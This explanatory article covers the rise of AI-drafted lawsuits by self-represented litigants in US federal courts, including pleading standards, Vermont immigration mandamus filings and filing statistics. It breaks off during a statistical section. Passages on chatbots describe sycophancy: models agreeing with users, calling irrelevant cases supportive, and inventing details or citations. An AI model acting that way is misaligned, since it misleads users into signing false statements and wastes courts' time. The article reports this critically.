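# Lawsuits drafted with AI by people without lawyers in US federal courts

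## Suing without a lawyer in federal court

People can sue in US federal court without a lawyer, writing and filing the documents and arguing the case themselves. Courts call them *pro se* litigants, from the Latin for "on one's own behalf"; a plainer term is self-represented. For years they brought a small, steady share of federal civil cases, excluding the many filed by prisoners. Their number has risen steeply since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and a growing share of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, contains AI-written text. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), by Anand Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California, documented both trends.

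People disagree about whether to welcome this. Supporters point out that most people with a legal claim never bring it, largely because lawyers cost too much. If a chatbot can draft a usable complaint for next to nothing, people who could never afford a lawyer can put their case to a judge. Critics worry about the strain on the courts. According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, federal judges and legal experts describe a flood of self-represented cases into dockets that were already overburdened. Only Congress can create more judgeships, so the time judges spend on hopeless complaints delays people with sound ones.

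Arbel (2025), a law professor at the University of Alabama, expects in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that AI will greatly increase both sound and abusive claims, and thinks nobody can confidently predict the net effect. He fears that overloaded judges will respond by setting stricter standards for everybody. People would then get into court more easily but have fewer rights to enforce there.

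### A right to appear, but no right to a lawyer

Section 35 of the Judiciary Act, which U.S. Courts reproduces in full, let parties in federal court "plead and manage their own causes personally" or through a lawyer. The Act became law on September 24, 1789, one day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights to the states. Nearly the same words are still in force as section 1654 of title 28 of the United States Code, which Gillam (2025) treats as the present source of the right to sue without a lawyer.

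In *Iannaccone v. Law*, a federal appeals court in New York traced the right to sue without a lawyer partly to early colonists' dislike of lawyers. A Massachusetts code of 1641 let every litigant plead his own cause and barred those who needed someone else to do it from paying him.

The right covers only a person's own case. A layperson cannot represent a company, a partnership or even their own child (Gillam argues that state legislatures should let parents represent their children). William Iannaccone, the plaintiff in the New York case, could not sue a relative on behalf of his dead father's estate without a lawyer, because the estate had other creditors, including his father's doctors. But he could pursue unpaid social security benefits himself, because as the only surviving child he alone stood to receive them.

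The Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes, but courts do not ordinarily appoint one in civil cases unless someone's liberty is at risk, as in commitment to a mental hospital. Anyone else has to pay for a lawyer, find free help or manage alone.

The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which Congress set up in 1974 and which is the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, uses the term "justice gap" for the difference between the civil legal help low-income Americans need and the help available to them. To measure it, the corporation surveyed more than 5,000 adults in late 2021, including 2,003 in households at or below 125% of the federal poverty level. Of these low-income households, 74% had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year. Low-income people got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that substantially affected their lives.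 The corporation's April 2026 budget request announcement, *LSC says $2 billion needed* (Legal Services Corporation, 2026), still gives 92% as the result of its most recent survey and adds that the legal aid groups it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help.

The 92% figure includes many problems for which people never sought legal help, so it does not measure how often people were refused a lawyer. Low-income people sought legal help for only a quarter of their substantial problems, and 46% of those who did not seek help for at least one problem gave cost as a reason. The figure also includes common problems that mostly belong in state courts, such as evictions and custody disputes, so it is not an estimate of potential federal lawsuits.

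The gap also affects many people who are not poor. In 2026, a single person making more than $19,950 a year earned too much to qualify for legal aid funded by the corporation. The 52% of American adults who count as middle class would almost certainly not get a free lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026). Lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, according to a 2023 figure that Arbel cites. In the 2021 survey, even people with incomes at least four times the poverty level did not get enough legal help for 78% of their substantial problems.

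### The course of a case

Suppose a man finds someone else's debt on his credit report. He sends the credit bureau proof, but the bureau doesn't remove the debt, and a bank refuses him a car loan. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute, gives him a claim if the bureau failed to investigate his dispute reasonably. He decides to sue without a lawyer.

In the complaint, the plaintiff must first show that a federal court may hear the case. Federal courts take cases that arise under federal law, as his does, and disputes between people from different states over more than $75,000. He must then give his legal theory, the facts behind it and the remedy he wants, and sign the document. The same Federal Rules of Civil Procedure apply in all 94 federal district courts, but each court adds local rules, which he must also find and follow.

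Filing a lawsuit in federal court costs $405, which Shah and Levy put at about double the median fee in state courts. A plaintiff who cannot afford the fee can apply for a waiver, or permission to proceed *in forma pauperis* ("in the manner of a pauper"), by giving a sworn account of their income, property and expenses.

Under the federal fee-waiver statute, a judge must dismiss a case filed with a waiver if the judge finds that it is frivolous or malicious, states no valid claim, or seeks money from a defendant who is legally immune. Judges commonly check for these problems before the defendant has received the complaint, so a plaintiff who is poor can lose without any opposition. The statute does not require this check for plaintiffs who pay the filing fee, although courts give extra attention to complaints from people without lawyers whether or not they pay.

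The plaintiff must next have the complaint formally delivered to the bureau, normally within 90 days. He may not deliver it himself, but if he has a fee waiver, he can have a U.S. marshal do it. The bureau then usually has 21 days to respond. It may file an answer, which admits or denies each of his allegations. A defendant without a lawyer has to write the answer himself, and he can lose by default if he misses the deadline.

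Instead of answering the complaint, the bureau's lawyers may file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once. They usually argue that the complaint would not entitle him to anything even if all its facts were true. He has to reply with written legal arguments by a deadline that varies from court to court. He may also rewrite his complaint once without permission, if he does it within 21 days of receiving the motion.

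**Discovery.** If the case survives, each side can demand evidence from the other: documents, written answers to questions, and sworn testimony in depositions. The plaintiff must draft his own requests, respond to the bureau's, and sit for questioning by its lawyer. To depose the bureau's employees, he must pay for a court reporter, which a fee waiver generally does not cover.

**Settlement or judgment.** The two sides can settle at any point, though a plaintiff without a lawyer would have to negotiate against professionals. If they don't settle, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. The plaintiff then needs sworn statements and documents, because the allegations in his complaint are no longer enough. Few cases reach trial. Shah and Levy, citing earlier research, note that self-represented people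 do worse than people with lawyers even in the same court and the same type of case.

The docket is the official record of a case, and each motion, response, order or notice of a hearing is an entry in it. Staff in the clerk's office make sure that each filing goes on the docket. They can explain procedure to a self-represented person but cannot give legal advice. The other side's lawyer reads the filing and decides whether it needs a reply, and the client pays for that work. A filing that needs a decision goes to the judge or to a magistrate judge, who handles much of the preliminary work. Law clerks usually help with research and drafting. Shah and Levy treat every docket entry as a demand on the court's time and count entries to estimate the burden on courts. This measure is rough because a one-line notice and a forty-page motion each count as one entry.

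### Generous reading and the plausibility standard

Two lines of Supreme Court decisions govern how a judge reads the credit-report complaint, and they don't sit easily together.

The older one begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). Haines, an Illinois prisoner, had hit another inmate on the head with a shovel, and officials put him in solitary confinement. He sued without a lawyer, claiming that they had denied him due process and that sleeping on the cell floor with only blankets had worsened a foot injury and a circulatory ailment. The trial court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed, holding his complaint "to less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers" and ruling that his claims, however clumsily written, entitled him to offer evidence.

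Haines also benefited from a lenient test that applied to all complaints, including those written by lawyers. At the time, a judge could dismiss a complaint only if it was "beyond doubt" that no set of facts could support the claim, which was true of very few complaints. The Court abandoned this test in 2007 in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, an antitrust case, and confirmed in 2009 in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* that the stricter replacement applied to civil cases generally. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani cable television installer in New York whom the authorities detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, blamed senior officials for the harsh conditions in which he was held. FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary* says the two rulings made it much easier for courts to dismiss a complaint.

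The replacement is the plausibility standard. The *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, a law-school handout, reprints the key passage, which describes a two-step test. The judge may begin by setting aside every statement that is only a legal conclusion, including any "formulaic recitation of the elements of a cause of action". The judge then takes the remaining facts as true and asks whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable. The plaintiff does not have to show that liability is probable, but a "sheer possibility" is not enough. Judges decide this using their "judicial experience and common sense", so two judges can read the same complaint differently. Most state courts require only that the complaint tell the other side what the dispute is about.

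Two weeks after *Twombly*, the Supreme Court repeated in *Erickson v. Pardus* the rule from *Haines* that judges must read self-represented filings generously. *Twombly* therefore did not overrule *Haines*, and a judge today must read a self-represented complaint generously while still requiring it to allege enough facts to make the claim plausible.

The credit-report case shows where generous reading becomes difficult. If the man cites the wrong section of the statute, or buries his claim under three pages of anger, a generous judge can look past it. But if he writes only that the bureau "failed to conduct a reasonable investigation", he has restated the legal test, which the judge may not treat as a fact. A judge who invented the missing facts would be acting as his lawyer. He can strengthen the complaint by adding the date of his letter, the proof he enclosed and the reply he got. He cannot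 describe what the bureau's staff did with his letter, because the records are in the bureau's files and he has no right to see them until discovery, which he reaches only if his complaint survives. A lawyer who had brought such cases would know which facts available outside the bureau are usually enough to support an inference that its investigation was unreasonable.

### Two decades near 11%

All this helps explain why few people went to federal court alone. State courts handle over 90% of civil litigation, under simpler rules, and people often appear there without a lawyer. In some state courts, 70 to 98% of cases involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to research quoted in Tahk (2023). Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year.

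The standard account of the federal figures is a 2020 study by Mark Gough and Emily Taylor Poppe, which covers filings from 1999 to 2018. Across all civil cases, 28% had at least one self-represented party. Prisoners account for most of those cases, since they nearly always sue without a lawyer. In non-prisoner civil cases, the average was 11.7%, with a low of 9.9% in 2006, a high of 13.8% in 2012, and no significant trend. These figures include cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer. They also reflect representation at the time of filing, so a plaintiff who hired a lawyer a month later still counts as self-represented.

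Shah and Levy round this to approximately 11% and use it as the baseline for the rise after 2022. They stress that the share held steady through the recession of the late 2000s, when many more people must have struggled to pay a lawyer, and through a wave of litigation over the Affordable Care Act. They suggest that suing without a lawyer was too hard for most people, whatever their finances. The steady share is consistent with that explanation, but it is based only on filed cases, so it can't show how many other people thought about suing and gave up.

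## How a chatbot turns a grievance into a federal complaint

The man with someone else's debt on his credit report may never have heard of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. To sue, he has to learn that he has a legal claim, pick a court and a defendant, write the complaint, find earlier decisions that support him, and answer whatever the credit bureau's lawyers file. A chatbot can help with each step, but it is much better at some than at others.

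### Recognizing a claim

If a person describes a problem in ordinary words, a chatbot can match it to a legal category, name the statute and list what the person would have to prove. Shah and Levy note that this could bring to court people who did not know they had a claim, as well as those who knew but could not pay a lawyer. Models were already fairly good at this in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 83% at spotting legal issues on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and scored high enough on a simulated bar exam to pass in every US jurisdiction. Newer models are stronger.

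Unlike an exam question, though, a real person's story often leaves out facts that matter. A lawyer would ask the man when this happened, because claims expire, and whether the bureau ever wrote back. A chatbot may ask too, but it can work only from what he types. Suppose the bureau had asked him for proof of identity and he never sent it. If he leaves that out, the chatbot will assess a stronger case than he has.

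Models also tend to agree with their users, partly because of how they are trained. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model toward the answers that people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. The request matters too, because a complaint is meant to argue one side. Someone who types "write me a complaint against the credit bureau" will get his grievance stated in confident legal prose whether the claim is good or hopeless. If he has never read a complaint, he can easily mistake that confidence for an opinion about his chances.

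The US insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over AI-generated legal advice, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law*. Nippon Life alleges that a self-represented litigant relied on such advice to challenge a claim that had already been settled, and then filed dozens of motions that, in the insurer's words, "serve no legitimate legal or procedural purpose". OpenAI denies responsibility, and Bennett Jones describes the case as unresolved.

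A careful user can look for weaknesses in a claim by asking the chatbot how the defendant would attack it. In *Filing a USCIS Mandamus Case Pro Se*, a green-card applicant who posts on the immigration-tracking app Lawfully as "that greencard better be green" describes drafting a complaint with one AI tool and asking a second to find errors in it. Where the two disagreed, the applicant researched the question independently. This can catch mistakes of law, but a second chatbot can't supply facts the user withheld from both.

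A stranger sometimes points out the weakness in a case better than a chatbot does. Mokhtari (2025), another Lawfully user, wrote that he had sued the government because his petition for his wife had been pending for more than two years. The first person to reply said that such petitions take three and a half to four years and that his was "processing normally". He disagreed, but a government lawyer could make the same argument, and it is better for a plaintiff to hear it before paying the filing fee.

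### Choosing a court: the Vermont filings

Both of those Lawfully users were suing U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications for green cards and citizenship. Some applicants wait years for an answer. They can ask a federal court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official perform a duty. The judge can only make the agency decide, and the agency may still deny the application.

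The most unusual figures in Shah and Levy's study come from the federal court in Vermont. Excluding prisoners' cases, the court received between 43 and 51 self-represented cases a year from FY2019 to FY2022, then 307 in FY2023, 1,121 in FY2024 and 1,018 in FY2025. Nearly all of the increase came from mandamus suits against the director of USCIS. Shah and Levy describe Vermont as a small court with a fast docket, and write that in 2023 online groups of immigrants began sharing instructions for using AI to file there.

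Vermont accounts for little of the national rise. In the Federal Judicial Center's database, 17.09% of non-prisoner cases in FY2024 had a self-represented plaintiff or defendant. Without Vermont, the share would have been 16.61%.

Shah and Levy quote parts of a Reddit post from December 2024 as an example of the instructions. The poster had passed a green-card interview in Miami, heard that the card would come in a month, and then waited two years. He asked Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that comes with Windows, to write him a writ of mandamus. "I knew just AI wasn't enough," he wrote, so he paid an immigration lawyer $150 on the freelance marketplace Fiverr to edit the draft.

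He then attached proof that he had tried everything else, including letters to members of Congress and his exchanges with the agency. He made six copies of the packet, one for the court and one for each of the five defendants, and took them to the clerk's office with a cover sheet and five summonses. After mailing the packets to the defendants, he went back to file proof of delivery. He also posted his petition online as a template, with notes in red showing what to replace. People who file a completed copy are submitting text that originated with a chatbot, even if they never used one themselves.

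The post shows how a person with no legal training can put a federal case together for a few hundred dollars, but it is poor evidence about Vermont. It appeared more than two months after FY2024 ended on September 30, 2024, and Vermont's self-represented filings fell slightly in the following fiscal year. In the text that Mokhtari reposted in October 2025, the author tells readers to file in the district where they live or where the USCIS office handling their case is, not in Vermont specifically. His own court was in southern Florida. He writes that he searched "long and hard" for a step-by-step guide and found none. He may have missed the instructions that Shah and Levy say had been circulating since 2023, but his post is not evidence that they existed.

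A more ordinary reason to sue in Vermont is that USCIS has one of its six service centers there. The law firm Shaheen & Gordon's *Attorney Ron Abramson Is Admitted to the U.S. District Court, Vermont* notes this in announcing that one of its partners could now bring delay suits against that center. A person suing a federal agency may generally sue in the district where a defendant is based, where a substantial part of the events took place, or where the plaintiff lives. Someone whose application is stuck at the Vermont center can therefore argue for suing in Vermont, wherever in the country they live. If the choice of district is wrong, the judge can dismiss or transfer the case, and LexisNexis (2024) warns that the government can ask for a transfer even when the choice is right.

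Some of the paperwork may also have come from businesses. Pro Se Pro (2024), a company suing the government for records, told the court that it provides materials for people suing without a lawyer over USCIS delays. Its customers are applicants for U visas, which go to victims of certain crimes who help the police. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (2026), USCIS objected that a plaintiff's use of a template bought from the company raised concerns about practicing law without a license.

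Three self-represented lawsuits in Vermont may also have had the same preparer. Three different plaintiffs gave the same suite in Dover, Delaware as an address, in cases filed in February (Vermont District Court, 2025), April and May. The suite could belong to a mail-forwarding service or to somebody who prepared all three complaints. The dockets don't tie it to Pro Se Pro or show whether anyone used a chatbot. Somebody would have to read the complaints to find out how much of the Vermont surge AI produced.

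The February case also shows that a suit like this may require little work from a judge. Its docket has three entries: the complaint, a notice that the plaintiff was appearing without a lawyer, and an agreed dismissal 85 days later. The docket doesn't include the reason for the dismissal, but the agency can end a delay suit by deciding the application. In a Lawfully thread started by Gomes, one applicant recalled that he prepared a petition with ChatGPT and got USCIS's approval five to seven days after filing. A government lawyer then asked him to drop the case. People whose suits failed are less likely to post about them, so such stories aren't evidence of how often this works.

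Even so, they suggest why a mandamus petition suits a chatbot. The important facts are dates and letters the applicant already has, the legal argument hardly varies from one applicant to the next, and the case may end before anyone tests that argument. Mokhtari spent $445, including postage, while the lawyers he called wanted between $4,400 and $10,000.

It is easy to make small mistakes when choosing defendants. The Reddit author's list included Attorney General Merrick Garland, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and USCIS Director Ur Jaddou, who had all left office by the time Mokhtari passed it on. A chatbot working from old training data can make the same mistake. Naming a former official in a suit over official duties usually does no harm, because the successor automatically becomes the defendant. A wrong name matters more in a private dispute. If the man with the credit-report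 problem sues the bank that refused the loan, he has sued a company that had no duty to investigate his letter to the bureau.

The Reddit author also told readers they could send the packets by certified mail or overnight delivery, but the federal rules require registered or certified mail for the Attorney General's copy. He expected a court decision within 20 to 60 days of filing, although the government has 60 days just to respond.

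### Writing the complaint

The best account of the drafting comes from "that greencard better be green." The applicant first gave the AI tool a full immigration history: every application, every request for more evidence and the reply to it, earlier approvals and denials, and the length of the delay. With the tool's help, the applicant turned this history into a timeline and then into a complaint. The complaint relied on five statutory provisions. Two gave the court power to hear the case, one covered the choice of district, one required the agency to finish its work within a reasonable time, and one allowed a judge to compel action that the agency had unreasonably delayed.

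Language models are good at putting a rambling story in order, separating the facts from the legal claims, and writing numbered paragraphs in the format courts expect. The applicant still checked the dates and citations repeatedly, because the person who signs a complaint is responsible for its contents.

The man with the credit-report problem needs the same help more than most, because the federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for common claims such as employment discrimination, but Shah and Levy found none for consumer credit cases.

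A chatbot can write several pages about the defendant's "willful and reckless disregard" of its duties, but under the plausibility standard a judge will disregard nearly all of it as legal conclusions. If the plaintiff doesn't provide the dates and documents behind the claim, the chatbot may write general accusations instead. It may also invent believable details, such as repeated phone calls the plaintiff never made. Invented details are worse, because the plaintiff could sign a false statement to a federal court without noticing.

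*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined self-represented complaints in civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases based on federal statutes, excluding those written on court forms. Complaints with strong signs of AI drafting cited far more legal authority than the others, yet judges dismissed them more often. A complaint needs few citations, and they can't make up for missing facts. But people with weak claims may be more inclined to use a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that AI drafting made the complaints worse.

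Paying a lawyer to review the draft could catch many of these faults. The Reddit author did this and thought his reviewer did "an amazing job", but other buyers can't be sure of getting the same quality. In the Fiverr listing *I will file federal complaint against uscis processing delays*, a seller named Kyle offers "court-ready" mandamus complaints. His profile describes him as both a lawyer and a "legal document specialist", and the listing gives his field as business law. A reviewer who only edits the draft does not appear in court, so the applicant has to defend whatever the reviewer approved.

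Even filling in the cover sheet involves a legal judgment, because the plaintiff must choose one code for the type of case. The Reddit author told readers to mark 465, for other immigration actions. The Lawfully applicant, in the same kind of suit, used 899, for review of an agency decision. Court statistics therefore put nearly identical lawsuits in different categories, which matters for any study that compares types of case.

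### Why chatbots invent precedents

A mandamus complaint can rest mostly on statutes. Other claims depend more on precedent, and almost any plaintiff who has to answer a motion to dismiss needs to cite some cases. Chatbots' best-known mistake is fabricating citations to such cases.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. In its reply to Nippon Life's suit, quoted in Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a tool that "relies on statistics to predict the most appropriate sequence of words". This works well for a famous decision such as *Haines v. Kerner*, because thousands of documents cite the case in the same way, making the correct volume and page number the most likely ones.

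An obscure ruling from a district court in Ohio may appear in the training data once or not at all. The model has still learned that a citation contains two names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year. When a user asks for a case in which a credit bureau lost on particular facts, the model is likely to produce a citation in that format whether or not such a case exists, because predicting text doesn't include checking that the case is real. Training can make this worse if it rewards correct answers but gives no credit for "I don't know", because a guess then has a better chance of being rewarded.

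Connecting the chatbot to a search engine or a legal database helps, since the model can then work from a real decision, but some kinds of error remain. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks AI errors in court filings, described two subtler ones to Michigan Public (2025). The model may attribute an invented quotation to a real case, or it may correctly cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, which is harder to spot.

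A layperson can catch an invented case by looking for it in a free archive such as CourtListener, and an invented quotation by opening the decision and searching for the words. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because they have to read and understand the decision, which is the skill they lacked to begin with. A chatbot's tendency to agree with the user makes this last error more likely, since a model asked for cases supporting a position may describe whatever it finds as supportive.

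In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said that "we know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems," including their likelihood of error. He counted more than 1,700 legal cases involving invented facts, decisions or laws. This count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many inventions went unnoticed.

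Ho and his colleagues blame the way the field is organized. Good tests are expensive, much of the necessary data is confidential, and the companies, law firms and academics who could run the tests have their own incentives and limits. When money is short, they suggest focusing tests on areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for advice.

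The older figures are a poor substitute because they come from a model several generations old and don't measure whether a chatbot gives a layperson real cases when asked for supporting ones. On LegalBench in 2023, GPT-4 averaged 90% at stating the conclusion that follows from a legal rule and 75% at interpreting legal texts.

### Answering the other side

Once the defendant responds, the plaintiff faces deadlines. The plaintiff can paste a motion to dismiss into a chatbot, ask what it means and have a draft reply within minutes. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of the federal court in Brooklyn, said at a conference that she had seen better pleadings and "some more informed responses to motions to dismiss" from self-represented people. But she also recalled a brief that seemed sensible at first and cited cases that don't exist, as Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts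 to Warnings, Sanctions* reported. Courts can punish the person who filed such a brief, even if a chatbot made up the cases.

Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) presents Amr Abouelmagd's case, in the same court, as its success story. His ex-wife had kept their three children in New York after a trip from Canada, where the family lived. In August 2025 he petitioned for their return under the Hague Convention on child abduction, a treaty meant to send children back so that a court in their home country can decide custody. Neither parent had a lawyer. He relied on friends, court clerks and ChatGPT, which helped him write his many motions and objections.

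In *Abouelmagd v. Semeniuk* (2025), Judge Orelia Merchant held three hearings, then ruled for Abouelmagd on October 31. She ordered the children's return to Canada by November 14 and left custody to a Canadian court. Within days, their mother, Abouelmagd's ex-wife, filed two requests to suspend the order, a notice of appeal and a motion for reconsideration. On November 4 the judge gave Abouelmagd until noon the next day to respond to the requests to suspend. He filed a document that same day. It responded to the notice of appeal instead, but the judge read it generously as his opposition to the requests. She then denied all of his ex-wife's motions.

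Abouelmagd's ex-wife then asked the U.S. Supreme Court for a stay, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor denied on December 3, according to the docket in *Tetiana Semeniuk, Applicant v. Abdelrahman Abouelmagd* (2025). Bloomberg Law overstates the denial's significance by presenting it as an indirect validation of ChatGPT, because refusing to suspend an order is not a ruling that the winning side argued well. Abouelmagd had already won before Judge Merchant, against an opponent who also had no lawyer. ChatGPT probably did help him keep up with a case in which a reply could be due in a day.

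Matthew Brown used far more AI and faced a much stronger opponent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, had sued him and his company. He defended himself largely without a lawyer, and later wrote a case study whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026). He connected several commercial language models to document stores and search systems, and set up specialized AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to help with research, drafting, discovery and deposition preparation. He also used the system to attack his own arguments, which directly counters a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user.

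The court nevertheless granted the commission partial summary judgment on liability. As of September 26, 2026, it had not decided what Brown would have to pay or do. A good lawyer might have lost the same case, so the loss doesn't prove that his system worked badly. Brown concludes that AI can make self-representation feasible in more cases without making the two sides equal. He also warns that cheap software hides the real burdens, which for him were time, technical skill and the risk of error. Few people suing over a credit report could build what he built, and most will have one chatbot and check its work only as far as their patience allows.

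## How far self-representation has grown

The federal courts received 41,490 self-represented cases in FY2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year from FY2005 to FY2022. The self-represented share of all cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. These figures come from Shah and Levy and, like nearly every number below, exclude cases brought by prisoners.

The study covers more than 4.5 million cases filed since FY2005 and draws on two sources. Table C-13, which the courts' administrative office publishes annually, shows little more than how many cases in each district did and did not involve a self-represented party. A database from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, has a separate record for each case that includes the type of claim and which side lacked a lawyer. Shah and Levy's records run through December 2025, so FY2025 is the last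 full year they cover.

The researchers try to exclude lawsuits by prisoners, who sue under different rules and for different reasons. They also try to exclude mass litigation, in which thousands of people sue over the same product, because it reveals little about how an ordinary person decides to go to court. Excluding mass litigation greatly changes the results.

### One court in Florida

At first glance, the official tables show self-representation falling. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* lists 41,788 self-represented cases for FY2025, down almost a quarter from 54,675 in the previous year's table. In FY2021, U.S. Courts counted 102,605, more than a third of all civil cases.

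The cause is the Northern District of Florida, which recorded 23,197 self-represented cases in FY2024 and 298 in FY2025. Shah and Levy found about 196,000 there in FY2020, over 1,400 times the district's normal level. They call this a mass-filing anomaly, and it probably comes from the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, which that court was handling at the time. They drop the district from the official table, which leaves the following counts.

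| Fiscal year | Self-represented, all districts | Self-represented, without Northern Florida | Represented, without Northern Florida | Share, without Northern Florida | Share in the case database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31,515 | 22,322 | 170,018 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 39,408 | 27,370 | 213,506 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 54,675 | 31,478 | 185,687 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,788 | 41,490 | 205,890 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

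The counts come from U.S. Courts and the last column from Shah and Levy.

Dropping one district does not remove all mass litigation from the data, because other courts handle it too. In FY2023, the first year of ChatGPT, the number of self-represented cases rose by 23%, but their official share stayed flat because represented cases jumped by about 43,000. The tables from U.S. Courts for FY2022 and U.S. Courts for FY2023 show that 80% of that jump came from three districts, New Jersey, Southern Florida and Northern Illinois. Southern Florida went from about 7,000 represented cases to nearly 20,000 and back to 7,000 a year later, a pattern typical of mass litigation. The counts are therefore a better guide than the share to when the growth began.

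### What "nearly doubled" refers to

Shah and Levy describe two different increases in the same or similar words. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose 99%, from an average of 19,705 a year in FY2015 to FY2022 to 39,167 in FY2025. All self-represented cases rose 79%, from 23,210 to 41,490. The self-represented share of cases rose by only about half, because the total number of cases also grew.

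The 99% figure is the most relevant to chatbots because a plaintiff decides whether to file a lawsuit, while a defendant has to respond to one. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell over the same period, from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Cases with no lawyer on either side, like the custody dispute between Amr Abouelmagd and his ex-wife, rose from 775 to 1,081 but remain rare.

The plaintiff and defendant figures come from the case database, which puts the self-represented share for FY2025 at 19.9% instead of 16.8%. The share is higher partly because Shah and Levy can remove mass litigation case by case in every district, and most plaintiffs in those cases have lawyers. The three self-represented groups add up to 44,144 cases, so a share of 19.9% implies a total of roughly 222,000, compared with 247,380 in the official table without Northern Florida. The smaller total explains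 about two thirds of the gap between the two shares.

The rest comes from the additional self-represented cases. Shah and Levy's version of the database includes habeas corpus petitions from immigration detainees, who ask a judge to rule that the government is holding them unlawfully. Before ChatGPT, more than half of these petitioners had no lawyer. The official table groups these detainees with prisoners. In Western Louisiana, which has several large detention centers, the database has 779 self-represented cases for FY2022, compared with 147 in the official table.

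Either series can be used, but the two shouldn't be mixed. Between FY2022 and FY2025, the share rose by 5.2 percentage points in the official table and by 5.8 in the database. Taking the 11% baseline from one and the 19.9% figure from the other gives a rise of almost nine points, which neither series shows.

### Almost everywhere at once

To see whether a few courts were responsible for the growth, Shah and Levy compared each state's FY2025 count with its highest annual count from FY2005 to FY2022. The FY2025 count was higher in all but six states. Of the 94 federal districts, 14 had FY2025 counts below their earlier highs.

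The test is demanding, but it uses raw counts, so population growth in a state makes it easier to pass. The increase over the earlier peak also varied widely. It was 4% in Eastern Michigan, 90% in Western Texas and more than 100% in the District of Columbia.

At least two of the six exceptions look doubtful. Louisiana falls short in the database because detainees filed so many petitions there in FY2022. In the official table, which excludes those petitions, its self-represented cases rose from 332 that year to 615 in FY2025. Arizona also falls short in the database, but its cases rose from 352 to 621 in the official table. The two sources differ on Arizona by several hundred cases. Detainee petitions can't explain the difference, because they would make the database's number larger, and it is the smaller of the two.

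According to the official tables, Central California, which includes Los Angeles, has added more cases than any other court since FY2022, but it accounts for less than 7% of the national increase.

### An earlier rise

Shah and Levy write that the increase has no precedent in 25 years of records. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy's data contain a precedent, because self-represented filings grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012 and their share rose from 10% to 14%. Gough and Taylor Poppe's *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (2020) also shows the 2012 peak.

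The earlier rise shows that the self-represented share did not stay flat at 11%, but the recent rise is considerably larger. Self-represented cases grew by 86% in the three years after FY2022, and the official share is now about three points above its 2012 high. The comparison with each state's record year also accounts for the earlier rise, since many districts set their old records between 2011 and 2013.

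Georgetown Law also points out that filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The case database shows the same rise, but from a low point during the pandemic. The self-represented share fell from 14.1% in FY2019 to 12.5% in FY2021, and by FY2022 had only returned to its pre-pandemic level of 14.1%.

### A steeper trend

Cohen-Sasson, a researcher at the University of Miami School of Law, separately analyzed about 2.8 million filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. Shah and Levy used the same Federal Judicial Center database, so the analysis is a check on their methods more than on their source. Cohen-Sasson counts a case as self-represented only if the plaintiff has no lawyer, and splits the data at November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

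The share was 11.33% before that date and 16.94% after it. The second figure is an average over almost three years, so it understates the share at the end of that period. In the last quarter of FY2025 (July to September), 22.3% of cases had a self-represented plaintiff. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), another version of the paper, gives the same before-and-after shares.

The averaging also explains why Cohen-Sasson's increase in the number of cases looks so much smaller than Shah and Levy's. In Cohen-Sasson's data, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after, a rise of 55%. Shah and Levy's 99% rise compares the earlier years with FY2025 alone. Cohen-Sasson's pool of cases is also smaller, at around 151,000 a year. It includes only original filings, which normally exclude lawsuits that defendants moved from state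 to federal court.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the share was already rising. Cohen-Sasson therefore uses interrupted time-series analysis, which fits one trend line to the period before an event and checks how the later data depart from it. The standard model is:

*Y* = *a* + *b* · *t* + *c* · *D* + *d* · (*t* − *T*) · *D* + error

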